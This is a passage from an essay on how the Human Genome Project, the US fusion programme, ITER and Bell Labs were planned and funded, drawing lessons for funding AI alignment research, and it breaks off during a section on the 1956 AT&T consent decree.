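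NIH and DOE had intended to revise the plan about once a year, but they replaced the first five-year plan after three years, when progress had outrun parts of it, and issued another in 1998. By January 2000 the centres were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second.

The Human Genome Project survived a large change in its tools, which is encouraging, but the human genome, unlike AI systems, stayed the same throughout.

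### The Bermuda Principles

Scientists usually keep their data private until they publish. In 1991 the two American agencies gave genome researchers six months to release theirs. In 1996 the Wellcome Trust convened a meeting in Bermuda, where John Sulston, of the Sanger Centre in Britain, and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St Louis, persuaded the sequencing centres to adopt the Bermuda Principles. Under these, centres would place assembled stretches of 1,000 to 2,000 bases or more in the public domain within 24 hours.

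The rule let outside researchers start work early, and it probably also made the project easier to run. No central body controlled the money, so the managers could not enforce the schedule through a common budget. But they and all the centres could see from the public database how much each centre had finished.

Daily release suited DNA sequences better than it would suit some alignment research. The genome centres' main risk was that a competitor would use their data, as one soon did. In alignment research, publishing a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, for example, might help attackers before developers could respond.

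### Celera and the new deadline

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers formed Celera Genomics, a company that intended to sequence the human genome and sell access to the results. The public project's leaders worried that scientists might have to pay for a subscription to read the genome. Celera could freely use everything the public centres released.

That October the third plan, *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998), brought the completion date forward by two years, to the end of 2003. Goodman (1998) noted in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that the planners themselves used the word "audacious". They also added a working draft, due by the end of 2001. It would be less accurate and less continuous than the finished sequence, but the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the renamed NIH genome centre, expected it to be very useful for finding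 genes.

In February 1999, with less than 15 per cent of the genome sequenced, Collins proposed bringing the deadline for the draft forward by another eighteen months, to spring 2000. Centres that tried to more than double or triple their output in a year had nearly always failed, and he was asking for a tenfold increase in a few months. The centres' directors were worried but agreed. Repeated attempts to merge the public project with Celera's failed, but the two groups announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000 and published them simultaneously in February 2001.

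Celera probably deserves some credit for the project's speed, but Sulston, Waterston and Eric Lander, who ran another large centre, had been asking for a faster schedule since the mid-1990s. The necessary automation was also ready by 1999, and Congress was doubling the NIH budget. The race could also have done damage, because the draft got the headlines and might have seemed like the end of the project. But the public centres had a written standard for the finished sequence and spent almost three more years meeting it.

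In a 2013 study, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams measured how Celera's restrictions affected later work on genes that it had sequenced before the public project did. Celera used contracts to limit what others could do with its data on these genes, but lost control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which had happened for all of them by 2003. Williams compared these genes with others that the public project had sequenced over the same period. By 2009, the genes Celera had once controlled had led to about 20 to 30 per cent less research and product development, measured by publications linking genes to traits and by diagnostic tests.

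Celera's genes might have been less interesting to scientists. To check, Williams also followed individual genes over time and found that work on them picked up after the restrictions ended. This makes the result fairly convincing, though it applies to Celera's contracts and not to every form of ownership. In a 2019 study of patents on human genes, she and Bhaven Sampat found little effect on later research. Comparing genes also doesn't capture any benefit from Celera speeding up the whole project.

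### A reserved share for ethics

Under Watson, the genome project became the first large scientific effort to reserve part of its budget for studying its own ethical, legal and social implications. The 1990 plan set this share at about 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 per cent of its genome budget this way, and NHGRI's *Congressional Justification FY 2025* still lists the share as 5 per cent of the institute's research budget.

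The fixed share gave researchers steady funding that project managers could not take back when sequencing ran short of money. The researchers worked on genetic privacy, the fair use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, and education. Over three decades the programme also built a field with its own research centres and early-career training.

Critics objected that the programme paid for studies but had no reliable way to turn them into policy. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations called for an independent body to review policy on genetic information. The programme also had an obvious conflict of interest, since the agencies running the project were paying the people who examined it.

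Collins and his co-authors replied that the research had shaped the law. By 2003 more than forty American states had passed bills against genetic discrimination, many using model language that grew out of the programme, and more than 3,000 judges had attended its workshops on genetics. Congress passed a national law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, in 2008. This account of the programme's success comes from its own leaders, and some states would no doubt have acted anyway, but the use of model language is good evidence that legislators were reading the work.

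The reply is weaker on the charge that ethics research had little influence on the science. The achievements that Collins and his co-authors list all concern what society did with genetics, not how the project did its sequencing. The project had ethical problems of its own. *The Losses* (Contingent Magazine, 2025), by the genome institute's former archivist Zachary Utz, says that volunteers in Buffalo, New York, who donated their DNA to the project were misled. A journalist examined the episode in 2024, two decades after the project ended.

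An AI developer could easily reserve a share of its budget for alignment research, as the genome project did for ethics, and this would protect alignment researchers from the usual budget cuts. They would still need separate authority to have any say over whether the developer releases a model, and the genome project's ethicists never had comparable authority.

### After the finish

The project's leaders declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early. According to AP, Collins put the saving at $400 million when he retired from NIH. The project had met its leaders' standard, but that standard covered only the part of the genome that contains most genes. The 1988 memorandum had called for the complete sequence. About 8 per cent was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together.

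An international group of researchers, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, published the missing sequence in 2022, using newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. The cells it studied had no Y chromosome, so the Y sequence followed in 2023. Stopping in 2003 looks right in hindsight, because spending more on the old machines would probably have added very little. But the project met its goal partly because its managers had chosen an achievable definition of finished.

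NHGRI stayed open after the project ended. By its own account, it took on two larger roles: developing technology for biomedical researchers in general, and helping to bring genomics into medicine. By 2023 it had 356 staff and a budget of $660.5 million, more than three times the yearly sum in the original plan, before adjusting for inflation. Its managers changed the mission openly, but the new one has no obvious end point. One could also ask why genomics needs a separate institute if the aim is for every other institute to use it.

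In 2025, the Trump administration's budget proposed to reduce NIH's 27 institutes and centres to eight (Axios, 2025) and to fold NHGRI into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. Only Congress can restructure NIH, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), and Congress instead gave NHGRI $663.2 million for 2026. For 2027, the administration has requested $620 million for NHGRI, according to Hutter's *Director’s Update* (2026), and does not propose to eliminate or merge it.

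Congress could protect the institute's budget but not its leaders. Eric Green had directed the institute since 2009, and his term ended on 17 March 2025. NIH had submitted the paperwork to renew it, but the renewal never came, according to Fierce Biotech's *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs* (2025). MedTech Dive describes him as the first NIH institute director removed in Trump's second term. He later became chief medical officer of Illumina, which makes sequencing machines. Fierce Biotech also reported that his deputy, Vence Bonham, took charge for two weeks before NIH put him on leave. At CERN, by contrast, no single government can remove the director.

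Layoffs across NIH followed in April, targeting 1,200 people according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Gets Institute, Center Acting Directors After Mass Layoffs* (2025), as the administration centralised work such as communications. NHGRI lost its whole communications office, including the history programme that had preserved about half a million pages of genome project records. Utz, who had looked after the records, wrote that the archive was effectively inaccessible.

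By May 2026, Carolyn Hutter was the institute's acting director. In August NIH (2026) named Judy Cho, a geneticist from Mount Sinai in New York, as the permanent director. Her planned start date, 23 August, was more than seventeen months after Green's departure.

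## Fusion research: seventy-five years of changing budgets

The Human Genome Project finished in thirteen years, but the American fusion programme, which began in 1951, has not yet reached its goal of a power station powered by the process that makes the Sun shine. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so researchers have to heat the fuel, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), to tens of millions of degrees. The fuel then becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which magnets have to keep away from the container walls. The most successful magnetic container so far is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed in the 1960s.

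Fusion physicists measure progress by Q, the ratio of the fusion power a plasma produces to the power that heats it. An experiment breaks even at Q = 1, and a power station would need a Q above 10. By 2000 the largest tokamaks had reached about 0.6. Researchers therefore had an agreed number to improve, and in thirty years they raised the fusion power of their tokamaks nearly a trillionfold. Yet Congress cut the US fusion programme's budget by more than two-thirds after inflation between 1977 and 2000, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history by the Congressional Research Service.

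### Dates that depended on money

For its first two decades the programme was small. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research, spent under $35 million a year on it through the 1960s, while inflation reduced what the money could buy. Rowberg's figures show what happened next:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | In 2000 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 29.3 | 126.0 |
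| 1974 | 56.8 | 189.8 |
| 1977 | 312.4 | 815.3 |
| 1984 | 470.8 | 739.1 |
| 1991 | 275.3 | 336.4 |
| 1995 | 372.6 | 410.6 |
| 1996 | 244.1 | 263.1 |
| 2000 | 250.0 | 250.0 |

The fusion budget peaked in 1984 in nominal terms, but in 1977 after adjusting for inflation. The 1977 peak followed the oil shock of 1973, which had made energy a national emergency. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) reports that the question for fusion researchers became what they could deliver and by when.

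In July 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, published a plan that tied the completion date of a demonstration fusion power station to the level of funding. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), written by the plan's author, recalls that fusion electricity could have reached the grid by 2000 if the government had promptly built a series of test facilities. The administration preferred to spend less, and Congress learned that the plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee in charge called this delay "unacceptable" and added money.

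This was a sensible way to plan because politicians who chose the cheaper schedule had to accept its later date and could see what an earlier one would cost. A second exercise in 1979 put the total cost at $12.1 billion for a plant by 1995 and $11.9 billion for one by 2000, so finishing five years sooner would add less than 2 per cent. The difficulty was annual spending, which would exceed $1 billion on the faster schedule but peak at $700 million on the slower one.

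Congress wrote the target of 2000 into the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980. The Act set the programme's goals and authorised the spending, but Congress has to supply the money through a separate appropriation each year, and it never appropriated enough. The slower schedule would have cost about $22 billion in 2000 dollars. Rowberg's figures for 1981 to 2000 add up to about $9.3 billion, or 42 per cent of that.

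The plan was never fully funded, so the delay is poor evidence that the planners were wrong. Rowberg thinks that with full funding a demonstration plant might have been running on time. That seems optimistic, since the later stages depended on plasmas that nobody had yet made.

The Reagan administration at first spared fusion because it believed that government should pay for long-term research and leave demonstration projects to industry. The request to Congress for fusion rose from $396 million for 1981 to $460 million for 1982, while the request for renewable energy fell from $654 million to $242 million. Being decades away from the market had protected fusion, but it soon became a liability. Oil prices fell, and in 1984 a House committee expressed concern that DOE, which now ran the programme, estimated practical fusion power was still 40 to 50 years away. Between 1984 and 1991 the fusion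 budget lost more than half its purchasing power.

An early cancellation was MFTF-B, a machine at Livermore in California designed to trap plasma between magnetic mirrors instead of in a ring. DOE spent close to $400 million on it and cancelled the programme as soon as the machine was ready, because a level budget could not cover the running costs of both MFTF-B and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), a large new machine at Princeton.

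### The cut of 1996

In the 1994 elections Republicans won both houses of Congress and set out to balance the federal budget. Fusion funding fell from $357.2 million in 1995 to $244.1 million in 1996, a cut of 32 per cent, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee's Report on Restructured Program* (1996). Rowberg's table shows a fall of about a third from either the previous year's budget or DOE's request, though he puts the cut at 40 per cent.

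Congress told DOE to expect level budgets for several years and to redesign the programme around them. It wanted more basic science and more work on alternatives to the standard tokamak. It also wanted the United States to remain a reliable partner in ITER, an international tokamak then at the design stage. DOE gave the redesign to an advisory committee under Robert Conn, a fusion engineer at the University of California, San Diego.

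The committee compared three budgets. With $275 million a year, DOE could run TFTR for up to two more years. With $250 million, close to what Congress had offered, TFTR would have to close during 1997. With much less, DOE could not support both a strong domestic programme and ITER. TFTR had cost about $1 billion and was in an unusually productive period. AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996) reprints the committee's statement that DOE had to end TFTR's work early "for lack of" about $25 million.

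Congress appropriated between $229 million and $233 million in each of the next three years, less than even the $250 million. TFTR closed in 1997, and DOE left ITER in 1998 on Congress's instructions, so the conflict came about when the committee had predicted.

The committee also recommended changing the programme's mission from working towards a power station by a set date to developing the knowledge needed for one. The programme became Fusion Energy Sciences, and DOE dropped its 2025 target for commercial fusion. Conn summed up the new purpose as "Science with an Energy Goal". In 1998 Congress moved the programme's budget from DOE's energy account to its science account.

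This probably helped to stabilise the budget, which rose to $250 million in 2000, but it changed how the government judged progress. Michael Holland, the White House budget official who examined fusion spending, told researchers in 1999 that he judged them by the same criteria as high-energy physicists. In his personal view, technology work was a wise investment if it served the science. Under that rule, an engineer looking for a wall material that could last for years in a power station had a weak claim to funding, even though a power station would need one. Dean reports that Holland's office at first proposed cutting all the remaining engineering work from the budget, then relented.

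### What the programme preserved

The 1996 strategic plan presented the change as a way to wait, promising to "maintain the fusion infrastructure and many of the competencies" until an energy programme became affordable. Fusion Energy Base, a website that follows the fusion industry, quotes this passage and calls it prophetic, because in November 2025 DOE created an Office of Fusion outside its Office of Science.

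Plasma physics research continued through the lean years, and without it fusion companies would have had far fewer experts to work with. The other two large American tokamaks, at General Atomics in San Diego and at MIT, kept running after TFTR closed, and universities kept training plasma physicists. Researchers from MIT later founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the best-funded fusion companies. More than 800 scientists and engineers contributed to the national plan described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026). In November 2026 the department awarded $8.5 million to connect private companies with national laboratories and universities, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy* (2026).

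Engineering did much worse. In 1997 a presidential panel found that the budget did not allow significant American participation in an international programme on reactor materials. Dean wrote in 2004 that the engineering side was "a skeleton of what it once was". He ran an organisation that promotes fusion power, so he had a reason to complain, but the 2026 roadmap tends to support him. One of its three main aims is to build the infrastructure to close gaps in materials and technology. Some of those gaps would exist anyway, because nobody abroad has solved these problems either, but American engineers lost many years in which they could have worked on them.

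The Office of Fusion opened twenty-nine years after Congress cut the budget, a gap that spans most of a research career. Expertise survives that long only if people keep teaching it, and the programme taught plasma physics more consistently than reactor engineering.

The return to energy is also less complete than the new office suggests. By December 2025 DOE had so far decided to move only one programme there, which pays companies for reaching milestones (Zhang, 2025, *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*). DOE has requested just $10 million for the office for 2027, to cover staff, travel and other start-up costs (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *DOE looks to invest in nuclear fusion office*). In June 2026 DOE announced that the office's first director was leaving (Department of Energy, 2026).

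The roadmap aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, but DOE included a notice that it was not committing to specific funding levels. The 1976 planners, by contrast, told Congress what each date would cost. Marshall (2026) noted in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the roadmap came out while the administration was proposing to cut fusion spending. DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $755 million for Fusion Energy Sciences, down from $806 million in 2026. After inflation, even the 2026 budget is smaller than the 1977 budget.

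Fusion research continued through three decades of low funding, which might give alignment researchers some encouragement. But if an alignment team waited twenty-nine years for better funding, much of its knowledge would be about AI systems that no longer existed.

### Outside events

Conn argued that outside events had caused all the large rises and falls in the programme's budget since about 1970, and that scientific results had never been enough to produce a major, lasting increase. At best, good results had brought small gains and perhaps limited the cuts.

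His most persuasive example is a separate programme, inertial fusion, in which lasers or particle beams crush a pellet of fuel. DOE funds it mainly as nuclear weapons research. From the mid-1980s its scientists asked for a much larger laser without success, even though their results were good. In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground, and the weapons laboratories needed new ways to check that their bombs still worked. Weapons designers who had opposed the laser began to support it. The government approved the National Ignition Facility, and annual spending on inertial fusion rose from about $200 million to more than $500 million.

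Magnetic fusion's budget record also mostly supports him. After the oil shock, the budget more than quadrupled in real terms between 1974 and 1977. In the mid-1990s, TFTR produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, among the best results any tokamak had achieved, but Congress still closed it.

However, some of the growth came too early for Conn's explanation. The budget rose by 55 per cent in real terms between 1971 and 1974, and the 1974 fiscal year began in July 1973, before the oil shock. Congress was responding partly to the tokamak's early success, though people were also starting to worry about energy supplies. Conn is also wrong that fusion's budget did quite well after the Geneva summit of 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to develop fusion together. It fell from $440 million in 1985 to $335 million in 1988.

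He also gives too little weight to the researchers' forecasts. Rowberg sees the realisation that a power station was several decades away as a turning point in how Congress treated the programme. Cheap oil made fusion less urgent, but Congress also lost interest because the forecast date for a power station kept moving back.

Conn had led the 1996 restructuring, so an account that blames outside forces is convenient for him. But he also faulted the programme for narrowing its work until it was easy to attack. He advised researchers to balance science with engineering and to stay "at the ready", with designs they could defend when money suddenly became available. An alignment institute could likewise keep a costed plan for expansion in case an accident or a new government brings sudden support, though it would need to revise the plan far more often than a fusion laboratory would.

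### ITER and payment in parts

The Geneva summit led to ITER, though it did little for American budgets. ITER is a very large tokamak under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (Q = 10) for at least 400 seconds. The members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which rejoined in 2003. Europe covers 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the others cover 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unlike CERN's members, ITER's members contribute mostly in kind.

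ITER's members divided the machine into packages of parts, and each member has an agency that obtains its packages, largely from companies at home. Europe's agency, for example, worked with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto to build sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will hold the plasma. It finished the last one in 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Much of a member's spending goes to its own companies, which also learn skills they may be able to sell to later fusion projects. This gives companies in all seven members a reason to defend the project, and a minister who wanted to leave would have to cancel contracts at home.

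The same arrangement spreads delay. ITER's central organisation assembles the machine but does not control the money for most of the parts, so when a supplier falls behind, it cannot easily pay for extra help or hire another supplier. The parts have to be assembled in a certain order, so one missing part can stop work. If each of the seven members independently had a 90 per cent chance of delivering its essential parts on time, the chance that all seven would do so would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. When one member is late, they all bear some of the cost, because the others' finished parts have to be stored and the central staff still have to be paid.

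An ITER member can also cut its spending on its own without formally leaving, which a CERN member cannot do. The United States budgeted $200 million for ITER in 2025 and $171 million in 2026, and the White House has requested $77.5 million for 2027. Its Office of Management and Budget called the project "overbudget" and proposed to redirect the savings to domestic fusion. The effect of such a cut may only become visible later, when parts do not arrive.

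Paying in components also obscures the total cost. When ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced a new schedule in 2024, he would not give an overall figure because the project's in-kind funding is so complex. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that ITER will start operating in 2034 with deuterium alone, reach its full plasma current in 2036, and begin experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. The delay will add about €5 billion to the cost.

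The previous schedule set first plasma for 2025 and the use of deuterium–tritium fuel for 2035. The start has slipped by nine years, but the deuterium–tritium experiments, which matter most, have slipped by four. Barabaschi called the 2025 plasma "rather symbolic", since it would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine.

It is hard to say how much of the delay in-kind supply caused. Physics World mentions the pandemic, cracks in cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator's decision to halt assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Any of these could have delayed a project with a single funder. An independent review in 2014 had already found a "malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. In-kind supply probably slowed the repairs more than it caused the faults.

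Assembly has since gone well. In November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place, a 1,400-tonne module with five centimetres to spare on each side. The work is six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, and the last two sections are due in the second quarter of 2027, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on ITER's announcement. The lead is less impressive because the schedule is only two years old, but ITER had rarely been early before. Europe's costs are still rising. In October 2025 the EU's auditors warned that its estimated contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*).

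Political support for ITER has held up better than its schedule. Russia still has a role in the project despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports, whereas CERN let its co-operation agreement with Russia expire. One likely reason is that a member responsible for supplying parts is hard to replace. The United States, the only member to have left, did so in 1998, when ITER was still a design and no American factory depended on its construction.

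### The cost of choosing one machine

ITER's size has revived an old complaint that fusion researchers settled on the tokamak too early. In the early 1960s Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among the five approaches it was pursuing, and the commission refused because it was too soon to tell which was best. It was right to refuse, since the breakthrough of the late 1960s came from the Soviet tokamak. Princeton soon converted its machine, a stellarator, into a tokamak.

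By the 1980s, as budgets fell, American managers were protecting the tokamak by cutting other magnetic approaches, which the commission had refused to do. About 85 per cent of the programme was tokamak-related by 1997. That year *Fusion Research with a Future*, an article by Robert Hirsch, Gerald Kulcinski and Ramy Shanny in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attacked this policy. Hirsch had run the federal programme in the 1970s, when it turned towards tokamaks.

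They argued that no electricity company would ever want a tokamak, even if it worked. Physicists at Livermore had compared the core of ITER, as then designed, with the core of a new fission reactor producing similar heat, and found that ITER's would cost about thirty times as much. Neutrons from deuterium–tritium fuel would make the structure brittle, so operators would have to shut the reactor down for months every few years while robots rebuilt the interior. The United States had spent more than $12 billion on approaches using this fuel, and probably less than 1 per cent as much on approaches using cleaner fuels. They wrote that building ITER would prevent serious work on the alternatives for at least a decade.

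Supporters of the tokamak can reply that many of the alternatives were tried and did badly. Magnetic mirrors and several other designs fell short of expectations. Physicists also need to study a burning plasma, one that its own fusion reactions keep hot, and on the evidence so far a tokamak is the surest way to make one. An advisory panel in the early 2000s expected much of the resulting knowledge to transfer to other magnetic designs. Sibylle Günter, of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, told Physics World that she knew of no other project that would analyse the challenges as comprehensively as ITER. Hirsch and his colleagues had "faith" that at least one concept would eventually work, but they had no proven alternative to the tokamak.

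The years after 1996 partly tested their objection. DOE closed its largest tokamak, left ITER and, on Congress's instructions, put more emphasis on alternatives. Yet in 2004 Dean still described funding for several of them as very modest. Most of the money that tokamaks lost had left fusion research, which suggests that the shrinking budget hurt the alternatives at least as much as the tokamak did.

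The rising cost of experiments would have caused trouble for any approach. Rowberg reports estimates that a first test of a fusion concept costs less than about $10 million, a proof of principle $10 million to $100 million, the next stage $100 million to $500 million, and a machine for energy development $500 million to $3 billion. On a budget of $250 million a year, any concept that succeeds will begin to crowd out the others.

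But concentrating on the tokamak did not protect it either. In 1995 its critics could say both that researchers had settled on it too early and that the next machines would cost too much. Alignment researchers agree less about which work matters most than fusion researchers do, so they have even less reason to concentrate on one approach.

Private investors now pay for some of the variety that public budgets could not. The fusion industry's trade association counted 56 companies that had raised almost $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026, according to Heatmap News' *House Science Leaders Introduce a $10 Billion Fusion Bill* (2026). That is more than five times DOE's fusion budget. The money is spread unevenly. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a compact tokamak, has raised $4 billion since it began. No company has yet shown that it can generate electricity from fusion at scale,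 and investors who expect power stations in the 2030s may be less patient than Congress was.

Small public grants may have helped attract this investment. ARPA-E, DOE's agency for risky energy research, told Axios that the $134 million it spent on fusion over twelve years had brought in $1.5 billion of private money (Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026)). Some of those investors would presumably have invested anyway.

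The companies also lobby for public money. In September 2026 two members of the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to spend about $10 billion on commercialising fusion, the sum the industry had asked for. Lofgren had co-sponsored another fusion bill in 2001, which passed the House as part of a larger energy bill but had not become law three years later, when Dean was writing. If the new bill only authorises the money, as the 1980 Act did, Congress could pass it and still not provide the funds.

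## Bell Labs: research paid for by a telephone monopoly

For almost sixty years, American telephone customers paid for research at Bell Labs through their bills, so its researchers did not depend on annual appropriations from Congress as fusion researchers did. AT&T, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, set up the laboratory in 1925. Its staff invented the transistor and the solar cell and wrote the Unix operating system. Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, while working there. People who want companies to do more ambitious research still talk about bringing Bell Labs back.

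### A charge on every telephone bill

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone business. In 1956 they owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Local operating companies connected customers, a division called Long Lines carried calls between regions, and Western Electric made the equipment. Bell Labs designed that equipment and did research.

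Most customers had no other supplier, so state and federal regulators controlled prices. The usual rule let a telephone company collect:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Under the licence contract, each operating company paid AT&T up to 2.5 per cent of its revenue for technical and administrative services. State regulators generally accepted this fee as an operating expense, so if it rose by $1 million, the company could in principle raise its prices to cover the increase, and its shareholders lost nothing. Shareholders also had little to gain from cutting research, because regulators would sooner or later make the company pass the saving on to customers.

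The Office of Technology Assessment's *Effect of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, a 1985 study for Congress, describes the fee as essentially a tax on telephone calls. The fee came to at most 50 cents on a $20 bill, and about 30 per cent of it, or 15 cents, went to research. The operating companies could not withdraw and had little say in how Bell Labs spent the money. This was core funding, meaning money for an institution as a whole rather than a single project. A few state regulators sometimes disallowed part of the fee, arguing that the research did not benefit their state's customers, but they never seriously threatened the arrangement.

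Western Electric supplied about half the laboratory's budget to pay for designing particular products. It sold the equipment to the operating companies, which recovered the cost from customers over the equipment's expected life of 20 to 40 years. Telephone customers therefore also paid for much of the development work, but more slowly.

| Source of Bell Labs' income | 1975 | 1982 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
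| Western Electric | 48.8% | 54% | Designing and developing products |
| AT&T, largely from the licence fee | 34.1% | 32% | Research and systems engineering |
| Operating companies, paying directly | 9.5% | 11% | Computer information systems |
| Government work | 7.5% | 3% | Mostly defence |

Bell Labs' 1975 budget was $656.5 million, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, had $710 million for the following fiscal year. Bruce Hannay, who ran research at Bell Labs, told the magazine that AT&T did not add the cost of basic research to Western Electric's prices because nobody could have worked out how much of a physics programme belonged in the price of a particular switch.

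Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950 and 15,000 in 1965. Shortly before the Bell System broke up in 1984, it had 25,000 at twenty locations, according to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2026). Most employees designed telephone equipment. Only about 10 per cent of the budget went to research, which the Office of Technology Assessment defines as projects with no specific short-term benefit in view. Most of that research was applied, so the famous part of Bell Labs that a donor might want to copy was less than a tenth of the whole. At that share, research would have received about $66 million of the 1975 budget, and basic research only part of that.

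### Problems from a working network

Hannay said that Bell Labs sized each field of research roughly by how much it might eventually interest the telephone business, but he added that "we're generous in our interpretation about what might be relevant." The laboratory employed biophysicists, psychologists, economists and even astrophysicists. It excluded experimental high-energy physics, although its managers thought that some of the best minds in physics were working in that field. Within these limits, researchers had considerable freedom to choose their problems.

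According to the Office of Technology Assessment, good scientists wanted to work at Bell Labs for several reasons. They had secure jobs and excellent equipment, did not have to teach or apply for grants, and together published about 2,000 papers a year. They also worked near people from other disciplines and the engineers who would use their results. William Keefauver, the laboratory's head of patents, worried that breaking up the telephone monopoly would turn everyday conversations among these colleagues into a legal matter, with companies guarding their secrets from one another.

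Many of the problems Bell Labs worked on came from the telephone network. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky was looking for the source of static on radio telephone links when he detected radio waves from the Milky Way, a discovery that began radio astronomy. The laboratory's solid-state physics programme also arose from the technical needs of a growing telephone company, according to a 1977 history in Physics Today.

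The transistor shows how this worked. A telephone signal fades as it travels along a wire, so long-distance lines need amplifiers. In 1915 AT&T's engineers used vacuum tubes, glass devices in which a small electrical signal controls a larger current, to make coast-to-coast calls possible. But tubes were bulky, wasted power as heat and often burned out. Mervin Kelly, the laboratory's research director, wanted to replace them with something solid. After the Second World War he set up a group that included theorists, experimental physicists, a chemist and a circuit engineer.

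William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, had designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal. By his calculations it should have worked, but it didn't. John Bardeen, a theorist, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside of the material from the field. The group set the amplifier aside to study surfaces. On 16 December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain attached three metal contacts to a sliver of germanium and applied a signal, which came out nearly a hundred times stronger, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* (1997).

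Nelson's *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) is the classic account of the work. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* concludes from it that researchers moved back and forth between basic science and application, rather than in a straight line from one to the other. The physicists came to semiconductors with a practical aim, and a failed device led them to the scientific question that mattered. A manager who needed a product that year might well have stopped them when the device failed.

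Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs* points out that nobody has conclusively shown how much of the laboratory's success came from its structure and how much from lucky timing. Semiconductor physics was ready for a discovery in 1947, and AT&T was rich enough to hire the people who might make it.

### Sharing the transistor

AT&T licensed the transistor to other companies, although it could have kept the technology to itself. The government had filed an antitrust suit in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, and AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for licences. Some Bell Labs engineers also expected to learn from other companies' improvements.

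In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course at Bell Labs on how transistors worked and how to make them. Afterwards, more than 30 companies bought licences for a $25,000 advance on royalties. Readers of the published course notes nicknamed them "Ma Bell's cookbook". The Japanese company later known as Sony was struggling to stay in business when it bought a licence in 1953, and its pocket radio later made it internationally known.

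*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) estimated the effect by counting how often later patents from other companies cited the transistor patents. It matched 72 transistor patents with patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. From 1953, the transistor patents received about 135 per cent more citations than expected from this comparison. Citations did not increase further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access and training seem to have mattered more than the price.

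This comparison has an obvious weakness, because no other patent of the period was much like the transistor. The three economists therefore also compared how often the same patents were cited in different fields. As they expected, they found little effect in telecommunications, where AT&T still shut out competitors, and a clear effect elsewhere. They could not tell whether licensing produced more inventions or only earlier ones.

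### The settlement of 1956

The antitrust suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents for free to nearly anyone who asked, and later ones for a reasonable royalty. The Department of Defense had lobbied for AT&T because the department relied on Bell Labs for military research. AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, after the attorney general asked it for concessions that would do it "no real injury".

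The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 of the older ones with 70,180 patents from other companies, using much the same method as the transistor study. Other companies cited the two groups at nearly equal rates until 1954. In 1955, when such a settlement looked likely, they began to cite the Bell patents more.

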